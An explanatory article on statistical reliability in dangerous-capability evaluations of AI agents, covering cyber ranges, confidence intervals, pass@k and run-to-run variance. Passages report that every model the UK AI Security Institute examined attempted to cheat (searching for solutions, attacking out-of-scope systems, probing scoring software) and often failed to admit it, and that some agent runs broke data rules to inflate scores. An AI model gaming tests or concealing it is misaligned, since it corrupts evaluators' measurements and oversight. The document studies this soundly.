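# Statistical reliability and replication in dangerous-capability evaluations of AI agents

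## What is repeated when an evaluation is repeated?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that could cause serious harm, such as attack a computer network without human help. AI developers run these tests on their own models, and government institutes and outside groups also run them. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) made an early case for them, arguing that a general-purpose model could acquire skills in deception, cyber-offence or weapons design without its developer intending it. According to *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), testers at that time defined a behaviour they did not want and then improvised ways to draw it out of the model.

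Many of today's tests concern agents. An agent is a language model together with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) treats the pair as the unit under test, so the same model in a different scaffold counts as a different agent. An agent seldom takes the same path twice, because the model picks each piece of text partly by chance. One different word can lead to a different command, and the result of that command affects everything the agent does next. Evaluators therefore repeat their tests, but "repeat" can mean several things, and each gives evidence about something different.

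### One run from reset to score

Cyber evaluators use two main kinds of task. A capture-the-flag task is a security exercise in which the agent must find a hidden string in a vulnerable system. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the agent must chain many attack steps. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, built a 32-step range called "The Last Ones" that simulates an attack on a company. AISI estimates that a human would take 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish the range, and did so in 3 of its 10 runs.

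A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. The harness is the software that sets the tasks, runs the agent and scores the outcome. It starts each run by resetting the network, which undoes any changes left by earlier attempts. The agent then receives an objective. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the objective on The Last Ones as getting sensitive data out of a protected internal database. The model writes its reasoning and a command, the scaffold executes the command with the security tools of Kali Linux (an operating system for penetration testers), and the output is added to the text that the model reads before its next move. When that text grows too long, the scaffold condenses it. The agent scouts the network, exploits a weakness, steals credentials and moves from machine to machine until it reaches the objective, gives up or runs out of budget.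 On The Last Ones, the budget was up to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes.

Stopping rules differ a good deal between evaluations. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) allows 150 steps for breaking into a web application, 500 for moving through the network behind it, and two hours for either. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, gave two models 2.5 million tokens per run on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level capture-the-flag tasks. One model hit the limit in about 81% of its failed runs, while the other hit it in 19% and usually gave up long before. A harness records "failure" in both cases. (The limit was probably not what held the first model back, since doubling it made almost no difference.)

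Each run ends with a score. A capture-the-flag task is scored pass or fail, depending on whether the agent submits the right string. A cyber range allows partial credit, and The Last Ones groups its 32 steps into nine milestones. AISI therefore reports both that Mythos Preview completed the full attack in 3 of 10 runs and that it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

Most of these points introduce randomness. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, trace it to the agent, the environment, the wording of the task, the evaluation framework and the scoring function, and they count slow responses, retries and timeouts as sources. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* adds hardware to the list. Evaluators can lower the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its next word, but outputs vary even at zero.

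### Levels of repetition

The ten runs of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones all used the same agent and the same task. An evaluator can also change the task, the software, the model or the people when repeating an evaluation, and each change tests something different.

| What the evaluator changes | Question the repetition answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing: same agent, same task | How often does this agent succeed at this task? |
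| The task, within one kind | Does the agent succeed at tasks like this one? |
| The scaffold or harness | How much of the result comes from the software around the model? |
| The checkpoint (a saved version of the model's weights) | Does the result hold for an earlier or later version? |
| The training seed (the random starting state of a training run) | Would the same recipe produce a model with the same ability? |
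| The team | Do other evaluators, with their own access and choices, find the same? |
| The setting, from test to real use | Does it happen against real targets, and over many more runs? |

Repeating an evaluation gives no evidence about how the result would change if the things held fixed were varied. A thousand more runs on The Last Ones would give a precise estimate of how often Mythos Preview completes that range, but would not show how it would do on another. When AISI tested the same model on "Cooling Tower", a range built around industrial control equipment, the model could not complete it. *RangeFactory* (2026) instead uses 1,148 ranges, with a single run for each combination of model, range and condition. This works well for estimating average performance across ranges, but not performance on any particular range, where a single failure may be bad luck. The ranges are also less varied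 than their number suggests, because they consist of 287 attack chains, each in four versions of the surrounding network.

The American standards institute NIST makes the same distinction in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Evaluators often publish one number without saying which accuracy it measures.

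Evidence on how much scaffolds affect agent scores is mixed. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* calls their effect "outsized". Seah and colleagues removed individual tools and found no significant effect in their statistical model, but the intervention was mild. Python stayed installed on the machine, and agents that had lost the Python tool ran Python from the command line.

A change of checkpoint can matter as much as a new release. In AISI's tests, a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The effect of the training seed is harder to study because all runs of one trained model share the same weights, so more of them cannot substitute for testing a second trained model.

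Another team can repeat an evaluation more or less closely. In the joint exercise, testers from the UK, the EU and Australia ran the same two models, first checking that their set-ups agreed and only then varying the settings. This tests whether a shared procedure gives consistent results across teams more than whether the procedure is a good one. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. If a fully independent team fails to reproduce a developer's result, its limited access may be the reason.

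Real use is the level most readers care about and the furthest from the test. AISI's ranges have no active defenders, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone has given it network access, but declined to extend that conclusion to well-defended ones.

### The statistical terms

The **success probability** is the chance that a given agent succeeds at a given task in one run. Evaluators can only estimate it from the runs they observe. Three successes in ten runs give an estimate of 30%, but an agent whose true probability is 15% or 50% could plausibly produce the same count.

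The **standard error** measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true value. For a success rate p over m independent runs, it is the square root of p(1 − p)/m. Thus 3 successes in 10 runs give a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7/10), or about 14 percentage points.

A **confidence interval** is a range computed by a method whose ranges contain the true value in a stated share of repetitions, usually 95%. For 3 successes in 10 runs, the exact binomial method gives 7% to 65%. The textbook shortcut, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives 2% to 58%, but it is unreliable with so few runs.

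**Power** is the probability that a test detects an effect of a stated size if the effect exists. If an agent completes a range in 10% of runs and the evaluator counts one success as detection, an evaluation of ten runs has a power of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. In the other 35% of such evaluations, the agent fails every run.

**Within-task variance** is the spread of outcomes when the same agent repeats the same task, and **between-task variance** is the spread of success probabilities across tasks. An agent that always solves task A and never solves task B averages 50%, as does an agent that solves each task half the time. The first agent's variance is entirely between tasks, and the second's is entirely within them. NIST describes a language-model benchmark in which the tested models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on questions about logical validity. The models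 answered a given table question more consistently than a given validity question, but their success rates varied more across the table questions.

The distinction changes the standard error. Suppose an agent attempts 20 tasks 10 times each and succeeds in half of the runs. Mustahsan and colleagues give a simple formula that divides by the total number of runs, here 200, and yields a standard error of 3.5 points. They also give a decomposition, in which the variance of the average is the between-task variance divided by the number of tasks, plus the within-task variance divided by the total number of runs. If the agent always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest, repeating a task adds no information, and the decomposition yields 11 points. The larger figure is correct for a claim about similar tasks, but a claim about these 20 tasks alone would have no run-to-run error.

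### At least once, or every time

The success rate of a single run is not always the quantity of interest. An attacker who can try again at no cost needs one success, whereas someone who depends on an agent needs it to work every time. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. Bjarnason and colleagues give the estimators. With c successes in m runs of a task, and C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a:

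pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

If 3 of 10 runs succeed and k = 2, there are C(10, 2) = 45 ways to pick a pair of runs. Both runs failed in C(7, 2) = 21 of these pairs, and both succeeded in C(3, 2) = 3. So the estimate of pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or 53%, and the estimate of pass^2 is 3/45, or 7%. Plugging the observed 30% success rate into the probability formulas instead gives 1 − 0.7² = 51% and 0.3² = 9%. These plug-in estimates are biased, though the bias shrinks as the number of runs, m, grows. The counting method works only when k is no larger than m.

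When there are several tasks, the evaluator computes the value for each task and then averages the values. Applying the formula to the average success rate instead can give the wrong result. The steady and the erratic agent both succeed in half of their runs, so the formula would give both a pass@2 of 75% and a pass^2 of 25%. Those values are correct for the erratic agent, but the steady agent has 50% on both measures because a second try never changes its result.

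The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, warns in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that how repeated runs are scored changes what an evaluation measures. *AgentCyberRange* gives its headline results as pass@3, the chance that at least one of three tries succeeds. An agent that succeeds in 30% of single runs has a pass@3 of 66%. Pass@k assumes that tries are independent, but in a real attack a failed attempt may alert the defender and so affect later ones.

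### Can, cannot, and more often

Evaluators use their results to support three kinds of claim, and the evidence that settles one can be nearly useless for another.

In principle, one genuine success is enough to show that an agent *can* do something. Further runs show how often it succeeds. But some successes may not be genuine. The International Network's guidance notes that models sometimes find solution files left in the test environment or look up answers online, and it advises evaluators to read the transcripts. Even a genuine success shows only that the agent can do the task under the conditions of the test.

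A claim that an agent cannot do something is much harder to support than a claim that it can. Failures lower the plausible success probability but never bring it to zero, and they apply only to one scaffold, one budget and one amount of elicitation (the work of getting a model to show its full ability). Mythos Preview was still making progress on AISI's ranges when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens. Its failure on Cooling Tower was also weak evidence because it got stuck in the office-network part of the range, so the runs hardly tested its skill with industrial equipment. AISI cautioned against reading them as proof of inability.

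Showing that one agent does something *more often* than another requires runs of both, on the same tasks and with the same budget. The two checkpoints of Mythos Preview had 3 and 6 successes in 10 runs on The Last Ones. If both had the same success probability, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide in about 37% of such comparisons (by Fisher's exact test). If the true rates were 30% and 60%, an evaluator would need roughly 42 runs of each checkpoint for 80% power to detect the difference. The newer checkpoint's successes on Cooling Tower are further evidence of a real improvement.

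When two agents attempt the same tasks, the shared tasks can partly substitute for repeated runs. For such comparisons, Mustahsan and colleagues recommend McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks that one agent solved and the other did not. Differences in difficulty then largely cancel out. This is why the single runs in *RangeFactory* can still support a comparison. With the attack chains matched, enlarging the surrounding network cut the success rate of every model tested by 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points.

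## How much do identical runs differ?

When an evaluator runs an agent once per task, as in *RangeFactory*, repeating the evaluation would give a somewhat different score. The average over hundreds of tasks usually changes by a few percentage points, but a single task can go from success to failure. The largest datasets of repeated runs come from programming and data analysis, where runs are fairly cheap. The cyber datasets are smaller but show the same pattern.

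### Steady averages, unsteady tasks

Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source software projects. The agent has to change a project's code so that automated tests pass. The researchers combined three open-weight models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on all 500 tasks. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. DeepSWE-preview, a model fine-tuned for programming, scored from 28.8% to 32.4% in a scaffold called nano-agent.

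A range tends to widen as an evaluator adds runs, because any new run may be the most extreme so far. The standard deviation, roughly the typical distance between one run's score and the average, does not have this problem. It was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation √2 times as large, or about 2.1 points, so a two-point lead based on one run of each agent could easily be chance. (Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that about nine runs of each would be needed to detect it reliably.)

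These figures are small mainly because each score averages over 500 tasks. If the tasks are independent, the variance of a run's score is the average within-task variance divided by the number of tasks. A standard deviation of 1.5 points therefore implies an average within-task variance of about 0.11. The maximum is 0.25, which occurs when an agent solves every task half the time. With the same within-task variance, the standard deviation would be 5.3 points for a suite of 40 tasks and 34 points for a single task.

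The difference between pass@k, the share of tasks solved at least once in k runs, and pass^k, the share solved in all k, is the share of tasks with mixed results. In the scaffold R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run, 52.9% at least once in five runs, and only 15.5% in all five, so about 37% of tasks would give mixed results in a batch of five. The share was 27% for Devstral-2, a stronger model, in nano-agent.

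The International Network's joint exercise found mixed results even more often on cyber tasks, though over ten runs instead of five. Seah and colleagues ran two models, E and F, ten times per task on Cybench and on InterCode, an easier suite of 79 tasks. On InterCode, Model F solved 45 tasks (57%) in some runs but not others, and Model E did so on 39 (49%). The share of tasks with mixed results tends to rise with the number of runs. An agent with a 5% chance of solving a task has a 40% chance of solving it at least once in ten runs, but only a 14% chance in three. Some of the mixed results may therefore come from tasks that the agent nearly always fails.

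The scores for whole suites also varied. On Cybench, the standard deviation across runs was 2.0 to 2.4 points for Model F and up to 3.1 for Model E. These figures are small partly because both models solved only about a tenth of the tasks, which leaves less room for variation. On InterCode, the standard deviation reached 4.5 points for Model E and 5.5 for Model F under altered prompts. An agent that solved each of the 79 tasks half the time would have a standard deviation of 5.6 points, and few real agents are that inconsistent on every task. The 5.5 is probably partly due to chance, since the 95% interval for a standard deviation estimated from ten runs is about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate.

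*AgentCyberRange* reports three runs for each of six agents. In the web part, an agent receives only an application's address and must find as many vulnerabilities as it can. The 15 applications contain 110 known vulnerabilities. The strongest agent, GPT-5.5 in the Codex scaffold, found 31 of them across three runs but averaged only 17.7 per run. The published totals imply that it found 14 of the 31 in one run, 12 in two and 5 in all three. Kimi-2.6 found nine vulnerabilities, eight of them in only one run.

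The benchmark uses "pass@3" for two different figures. For GPT-5.5 on the web tasks, the headline figure of 16.1% is the average success rate of three runs. The other figure, 28.2%, is the share of targets on which at least one of three runs succeeded, which is the usual meaning of pass@3. The ratio of the second figure to the first shows how much the runs overlap. It would be 1 if all three runs succeeded on the same targets and 3 if no two runs shared a success.

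| Model in the agent | Web: average run | Web: at least once in three | Ratio | Network: average run | Network: at least once in three | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1% | 28.2% | 1.8 | 31.7% | 43.9% | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.5% | 26.4% | 1.8 | 15.0% | 22.0% | 1.5 |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 12.4% | 20.9% | 1.7 | 13.0% | 19.5% | 1.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.2% | 15.5% | 1.9 | 11.4% | 19.5% | 1.7 |
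| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.2% | 18.2% | 2.2 | 12.2% | 19.5% | 1.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 3.0% | 8.2% | 2.7 | 5.7% | 12.2% | 2.1 |

(The network figures for Claude Opus 4.7 leave out 12 runs that ended in a refusal.)

Each run searches an application for all its vulnerabilities on a single budget of steps, so the 110 vulnerabilities are not separate tasks. A run that uses its steps on one part of a website misses the vulnerabilities elsewhere. Some of the disagreement between runs therefore comes from incomplete search, and a larger budget might reduce it.

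### Why identical runs come apart

A single different token can change the rest of a run, because each token depends on all the text before it. Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of runs token by token and found that the two runs typically diverge within the first 1% of the text. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent at its recommended temperature, the median pair had diverged by the fifth token.

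One example comes from Django, a framework for building websites. The task was to add a method to a class called Paginator. Two runs of the model Qwen3-32B began with 93 identical tokens of reasoning. Then the first continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the second with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run correctly guessed which file held the class and searched only there, but it inserted the new method in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second run searched the whole directory, read more of the surrounding code and solved the task.

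*AgentCyberRange* describes a similar case from an attack. GPT-5.5 found a vulnerable message server in one of the simulated networks. In one run it tried a ready-made exploit from the toolkit Metasploit and failed. In another it wrote its own exploit and took over the machine.

These cases show that a chance difference can decide a run's outcome, but not how often it does. Runs diverge early whether or not their outcomes differ, so early divergence alone cannot explain why an agent is erratic on one task and reliable on another. Whether the task contains choices that are hard to undo probably matters more. The effect of temperature is consistent with this. Setting it to zero moved the median point of divergence for DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent from token 5 to token 56, but the scores varied just as much.

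Scores vary between runs even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable token and two runs should in principle be identical. Computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. That order can change with the hardware and with how many other requests the server is processing. If two tokens are almost tied, the tiny difference can change which one is picked. Bjarnason and colleagues take this explanation from earlier work and do not test it, but they do measure the effect on agents. The standard deviation was no lower at temperature zero in any of the six pairings of model and scaffold they tried. It was higher in four, rising for example from 0.7 to 1.2 points for Qwen3-32B in nano-agent. With ten runs per setting, those increases could be chance, but the runs were clearly not deterministic.

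Setting the temperature to zero can also change the ability being measured. It cut DeepSWE-preview's average from 31.4% to 20.4% in nano-agent and from 34.4% to 19.2% in R2E-Gym, but did not affect Devstral-2. In the joint exercise, which tested temperatures from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E did worse above 0.85, while Model F hardly changed. An evaluator who lowers the temperature to get repeatable results may therefore get results that are neither repeatable nor an accurate measure of what the agent can do. The inaccuracy is the more serious problem in a dangerous-capability evaluation.

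### Can a few runs rank two agents?

Benchmarks with hundreds of tasks give little information about how much results vary on one task. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) measured that variation by having agents do the same job 52 times. Each agent received a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, and could run up to 40 experiments to improve it. The researchers then scored the final program on a million flights the agent had never seen, using AUC, the probability that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the starting program scored 0.715.

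Researchers combined three scaffolds with two models and ran the six agents 312 times in all. The agents' average scores ranged from 0.736 to 0.746, a spread of 0.0095. The standard deviation between runs of the same agent was typically 0.0107, so the choice of agent mattered less than random variation between runs. When the researchers drew three runs from each of two agents with the same model and compared the averages, the weaker agent had the higher average in 28% to 44% of draws, where 50% would be no better than a coin toss.

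Very little of this variation was noise in the scoring. The standard error from the limited number of flights was about 0.0005, and retraining a delivered program changed its score by about 0.0002 in the cases the researchers checked. The rest came from the agents or from the commercial services the researchers used to access the models. Such a service can change what runs behind a model's name without notice, so an outside evaluator cannot fully separate the two sources.

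The 312 runs also included rare behaviour that a small test would probably miss. Ten runs broke the task's data rules. Five trained the program on labelled data reserved for checking it, and the other five used information from the whole batch of flights when the program was supposed to predict them one by one. These ten runs included the seven highest scores in the study, and removing all ten lowered the best score from 0.829 to 0.770. At a rate of 10 in 312, an evaluator would have about a 9% chance of seeing at least one such run in three tries and a 28% chance in ten.

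Small samples can mislead in the same way on cyber tasks. On the web tasks of *AgentCyberRange*, GLM-5.1 outscored Qwen-3.7-Max, 11.8% to 10.9%, in the single attempt that the benchmark reports separately. Averaged over three attempts, Qwen-3.7-Max led, 12.4% to 8.2%.

Large differences survive a good deal of noise, though. Devstral-2 scored 63.5% in nano-agent and 34.9% in R2E-Gym, a gap of 29 points that would have been obvious from one run of each. (R2E-Gym allowed 100 tool calls per task and nano-agent 500, which may account for some of it.)

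Seah and colleagues found that the uncertainty in an agent's success rate fell over the first five runs and then levelled off, and concluded that ten runs gave no significant reduction over five. The uncertainty levels off because extra runs cannot average out the differences between tasks. Their conclusion holds for the average over a suite but not for individual tasks, where the success rate is still very uncertain after ten runs. If an agent succeeds in 5 out of 10 runs of a task, the exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 19% to 81%.

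### Hard tasks or an erratic agent?

Mustahsan and colleagues separate steady agents from erratic ones with the intraclass correlation, a statistic that medical and psychological researchers use to judge the reliability of a measurement:

intraclass correlation = between-task variance / (between-task variance + within-task variance)

The intraclass correlation is 1 if each task has the same outcome on every run, and 0 if all tasks have the same success probability, so outcomes differ only by chance. Mustahsan and colleagues ran GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, 64 times on each of 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. Level 1 questions take up to five steps, level 2 five to ten, and level 3 any number. The within-task variances below follow from their published figures.

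| GAIA level | GPT-4o: accuracy | Intraclass correlation | Within-task variance | GPT-5: accuracy | Intraclass correlation | Within-task variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.7% | 0.56 | 0.078 | 62.3% | 0.77 | 0.054 |
| 2 | 23.2% | 0.66 | 0.061 | 54.2% | 0.75 | 0.064 |
| 3 | 6.6% | 0.30 | 0.044 | 44.2% | 0.63 | 0.094 |

A low intraclass correlation is not enough to show that an agent is erratic. GPT-4o's is only 0.30 on level 3, meaning that 70% of the variance lies between repeated runs of the same question, and Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that single runs are essentially unreliable there. But GPT-4o's within-task variance was the lowest in the table. Its correlation is low because almost all the questions were too hard for it. It failed more than 93% of its attempts, so its scores varied little between questions.

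In other cases the inconsistency is real. On 50 questions from FRAMES, a test of finding and combining facts from several documents, GPT-5 was more accurate than GPT-4o (77% against 64%) but had a lower intraclass correlation (0.50 against 0.74) and a higher within-task variance (about 0.09 against 0.06). Mustahsan and colleagues advise developers choosing between agents to trust a gain in accuracy only if the intraclass correlation rises too. That seems too strict, because an agent that goes from never solving a task to solving it two times in three has clearly improved, even though it has become less consistent. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities most need to notice this kind of change.

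The estimates are also too high when there are few runs. For GPT-4o on level 3, the estimate was 0.43 with two runs per task and fell steadily to 0.30 with 64. Much of the fall comes from the formula, which uses the variance of the observed task averages as the between-task variance. Chance variation between runs inflates that variance by an amount equal to the within-task variance divided by the number of runs. An evaluator who has few runs and does not subtract this amount will overestimate how consistent an agent is.

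Researchers can make the same split between agents instead of tasks. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents four scientific tasks, such as predicting how RNA molecules fold. They tested 432 configurations, which differed in model size, time limit, instructions and other settings, and ran each one five times per task. On the three tasks they pooled, about 54% of the variance in scores among genuine attempts came from repeating a configuration and the other 46% from changing it. The configurations ranged from no help to a full recipe for the task, so run-to-run noise would probably account for a larger share of the variance among more similar agents.

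### Does variance grow with task length?

The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step range, is far longer than a typical capture-the-flag task. If longer tasks give more variable results, figures from short tasks understate how much identical runs on the range differ. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to vary more because an early difference has more room to grow. They state this as a finding in one passage, but they did not compare variance across runs of different lengths, and their conclusion leaves longer tasks to future work. Both of their scaffolds also gave the model the full history of a run, whereas the scaffold on The Last Ones condenses it, which may add randomness.

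For a task scored pass or fail, variance should in theory first rise with task length and then fall. Suppose an agent has a 98% chance of getting through each step and a single failure ends the run. The within-task variance is 0.02 for a one-step task. At 32 steps the agent finishes about half the time, and the variance is close to its maximum of 0.25. At 200 steps it almost always fails, and the variance is back at 0.02. The variance depends on how close the success probability is to one half, and length affects it by changing that probability.

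Partial-credit scores, by contrast, vary more on longer tasks, because there are more steps between an early stop and a finish. The same agent would complete an average of 9 steps on a 10-step task, with a standard deviation of 2.5, and 23 steps on a 32-step task, with a standard deviation of 11.

The GAIA results fit fairly well with the arithmetic of pass-or-fail scores, where variance is highest at a success rate of one half. From level 1 to level 3, within-task variance fell for GPT-4o, whose accuracy dropped towards zero, and rose for GPT-5, whose accuracy stayed near one half. The results are weak evidence about the effect of task length, because the levels differ in difficulty as well as number of steps, and every attempt had to finish within two minutes.

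*AgentCyberRange* tests agents on attacks against networks and web applications, and the network tasks take longer. GPT-5.5 spent an average of 85 minutes on a network and 28 on a web application. Yet for all six agents, repeated runs overlapped more on the network tasks. Success rates do not explain this, because Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen-3.7-Max each had nearly the same average on both kinds of task and still showed more overlap on the network tasks. The scoring may explain it, because an agent gets credit for each machine it compromises and can reach the machines near the entry point in most runs, even if it seldom gets further.

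## How many successes show that an agent has a capability?

One genuine success is enough to show that an agent can do a task under the test conditions, even if other runs fail. But the agent's success probability remains almost unknown. If an agent succeeds in its only run, the exact 95% confidence interval for its success probability is 2.5% to 100%. If it succeeds in one run out of ten, the interval is 0.3% to 45%, so the agent might need only two or three attempts to succeed again, or it might need hundreds.

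Some evaluators require more than one success. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* counts a task as "unlocked" only if a model solves it in at least two of its runs, to rule out lucky successes. For a dangerous capability, luck is a poor reason to discard a success. An agent that finds the right exploit in 2% of runs has a 64% chance of finding it at least once in 50 runs, and an attacker may well be able to run it 50 times. The rule also misses weak capabilities. An agent with a 10% success probability has a 41% chance of at least one success in five runs but only an 8% chance of at least two. Requiring a second success is more useful for guarding against scoring errors.

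### Checking that a success is genuine

Suppose a scorer wrongly passes 1% of failed runs, and an agent that cannot solve any of the 71 tasks in AISI's capture-the-flag suite attempts each of them five times. The chance of at least one false success in the 355 runs is 97%. Requiring two successes on the same task cuts it to about 7%, but only if the scoring errors are random. An agent that finds a way around a task once will probably find it again, so requiring a second success gives little protection against shortcuts.

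A hidden string is hard to guess, so an agent will seldom pass a capture-the-flag task by accident. The greater risk is that it gets the string by cheating, which AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines as an out-of-scope or forbidden action that achieves the goal through a shortcut. Common forms were searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer. Every model that AISI examined tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, over 475 runs per model.

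These are rates of attempted cheating, and they may be too low because AISI's automated monitor can miss cases. AISI staff also read transcripts by hand before publishing a capability result, and AISI knows of no successful cheating in the results it has reported. Asking a model whether it cheated is not a good substitute for reading the transcript, because models did not reliably admit to cheating, described it as wrong less than half the time, and often left it out of their written reasoning.

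Before counting a success, an evaluator has to confirm that the scorer passes only runs that reach the objective, and that the agent had no access to the answer. Cutting off internet access stops the agent from looking the answer up, but the model may still reproduce a published solution from its training data. The evaluator also has to read the transcript to see how the agent reached the objective. Breaking in through a weakness that the target's designers overlooked is still a real success, because real networks have such weaknesses too. But an agent that reads the answer out of the scoring software has not done the task, although breaking into that software may be worrying for other reasons.

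A recent AISI result falls between these cases. In December 2026, AISI reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no planted route for an attacker and much stronger defences than The Last Ones. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra all 11 that ran to the end, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. But a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the machines at the edge of the network (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, 2026). The successes are therefore good evidence that the models can take over the network from inside, but not that they can get in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run, so the mistake probably did not make the task easy. All 23 successes began from the same wrong position, so more runs would not have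 revealed the problem.

### Three in ten and six in ten

The older checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs, and the newer one finished it in 6 of 10. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds a result of 3 of 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI gives these counts without confidence intervals. The shaded bands on its chart of progress through the range run from the worst run to the best, so they are not confidence intervals for the success probability.

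The exact interval, also known as the Clopper-Pearson interval, comes from asking which success probabilities would make the observed count surprising. For 3 successes in 10 runs, the two limits solve these equations, where X is the number of successes:

P(X ≥ 3) = 0.025 at the lower limit

P(X ≤ 3) = 0.025 at the upper limit

The solutions are 6.7% and 65.2%. Fewer than one in 40 evaluations would produce three or more successes if the agent's success probability were below 6.7%, or three or fewer if it were above 65.2%. For six successes, the interval is 26% to 88%.

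If the successes are genuine, both checkpoints and GPT-5.5 can carry out the whole attack on this range with a budget of up to 100 million tokens. The successes are also unlikely to have been extreme flukes, since even the lower confidence limit on the success rate for 3 of 10 is about one run in 15.

Three successes in ten runs for the older checkpoint and six in ten for the newer one do not show that the newer one is better. Fisher's exact test calculates how often 9 successes in 20 runs would split at least this unevenly if the checkpoint made no difference. Of the 184,756 ways to divide the runs into two groups of ten, 68,332, or 37%, do so. The newer checkpoint would have needed 9 successes in its ten runs to bring this figure below the usual 5% threshold, since 8 gives 7%. An approximate 95% interval for the difference in success probability runs from 12 percentage points in favour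 of the older checkpoint to 60 in favour of the newer one.

The newer checkpoint finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 runs, and the older one never finished it, which strengthens the case for an improvement. If the older checkpoint also had ten runs there, an exact test that combines the two ranges gives a p-value of about 0.07. An improvement is then the more likely explanation, but the evidence still falls short of the usual 0.05 threshold.

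Agents with the same number of successes may also differ in ability. GPT-5.5 and the first checkpoint of Mythos Preview both finished 3 of 10 runs, but either could have a true success rate up to about 36 percentage points higher than the other's.

### Why the textbook interval fails

The textbook 95% confidence interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent results follows a nearly normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that this method suits benchmarks with thousands of examples but usually gives error bars that are far too small for those with fewer than a few hundred.

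The textbook confidence interval has two problems when there are only ten runs. First, the interval is always symmetric, but the number of successes can take only eleven values, and its distribution is lopsided unless the success probability is near one half. Second, the formula calculates the standard error from the observed success rate instead of the true one. When every run succeeds, it gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%, as if the runs had proved that the agent never fails.

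Two common alternatives to the exact interval avoid the worst of this problem. Wilson's interval still uses the normal distribution, but it calculates the standard error separately for each candidate success probability and keeps the values within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate. A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution describing which success probabilities seem plausible before the test, and updates it with the results. With a uniform prior, which treats all success probabilities as equally plausible, s successes in m runs give a beta distribution with parameters s + 1 and m − s + 1, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution.

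The last two columns of the table show how often each method's interval would contain the true success probability if an evaluator repeated a ten-run evaluation many times. If a method's stated confidence level were accurate, this figure would be 95%.

| Method | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 12 of 12 | Coverage if the true rate is 10% | Coverage if the true rate is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 2–58% | 30–90% | 100–100% | 65% | 84% |
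| Wilson | 11–60% | 31–83% | 76–100% | 93% | 92% |
| Exact | 7–65% | 26–88% | 74–100% | 99% | 99% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 11–61% | 31–83% | 75–100% | 93% | 92% |

The textbook method does worst when successes are rare, as they often are on the newest and hardest tasks. An agent with a 10% chance of success on each run fails every run in 35% of ten-run evaluations, and the textbook interval is then 0% to 0%.

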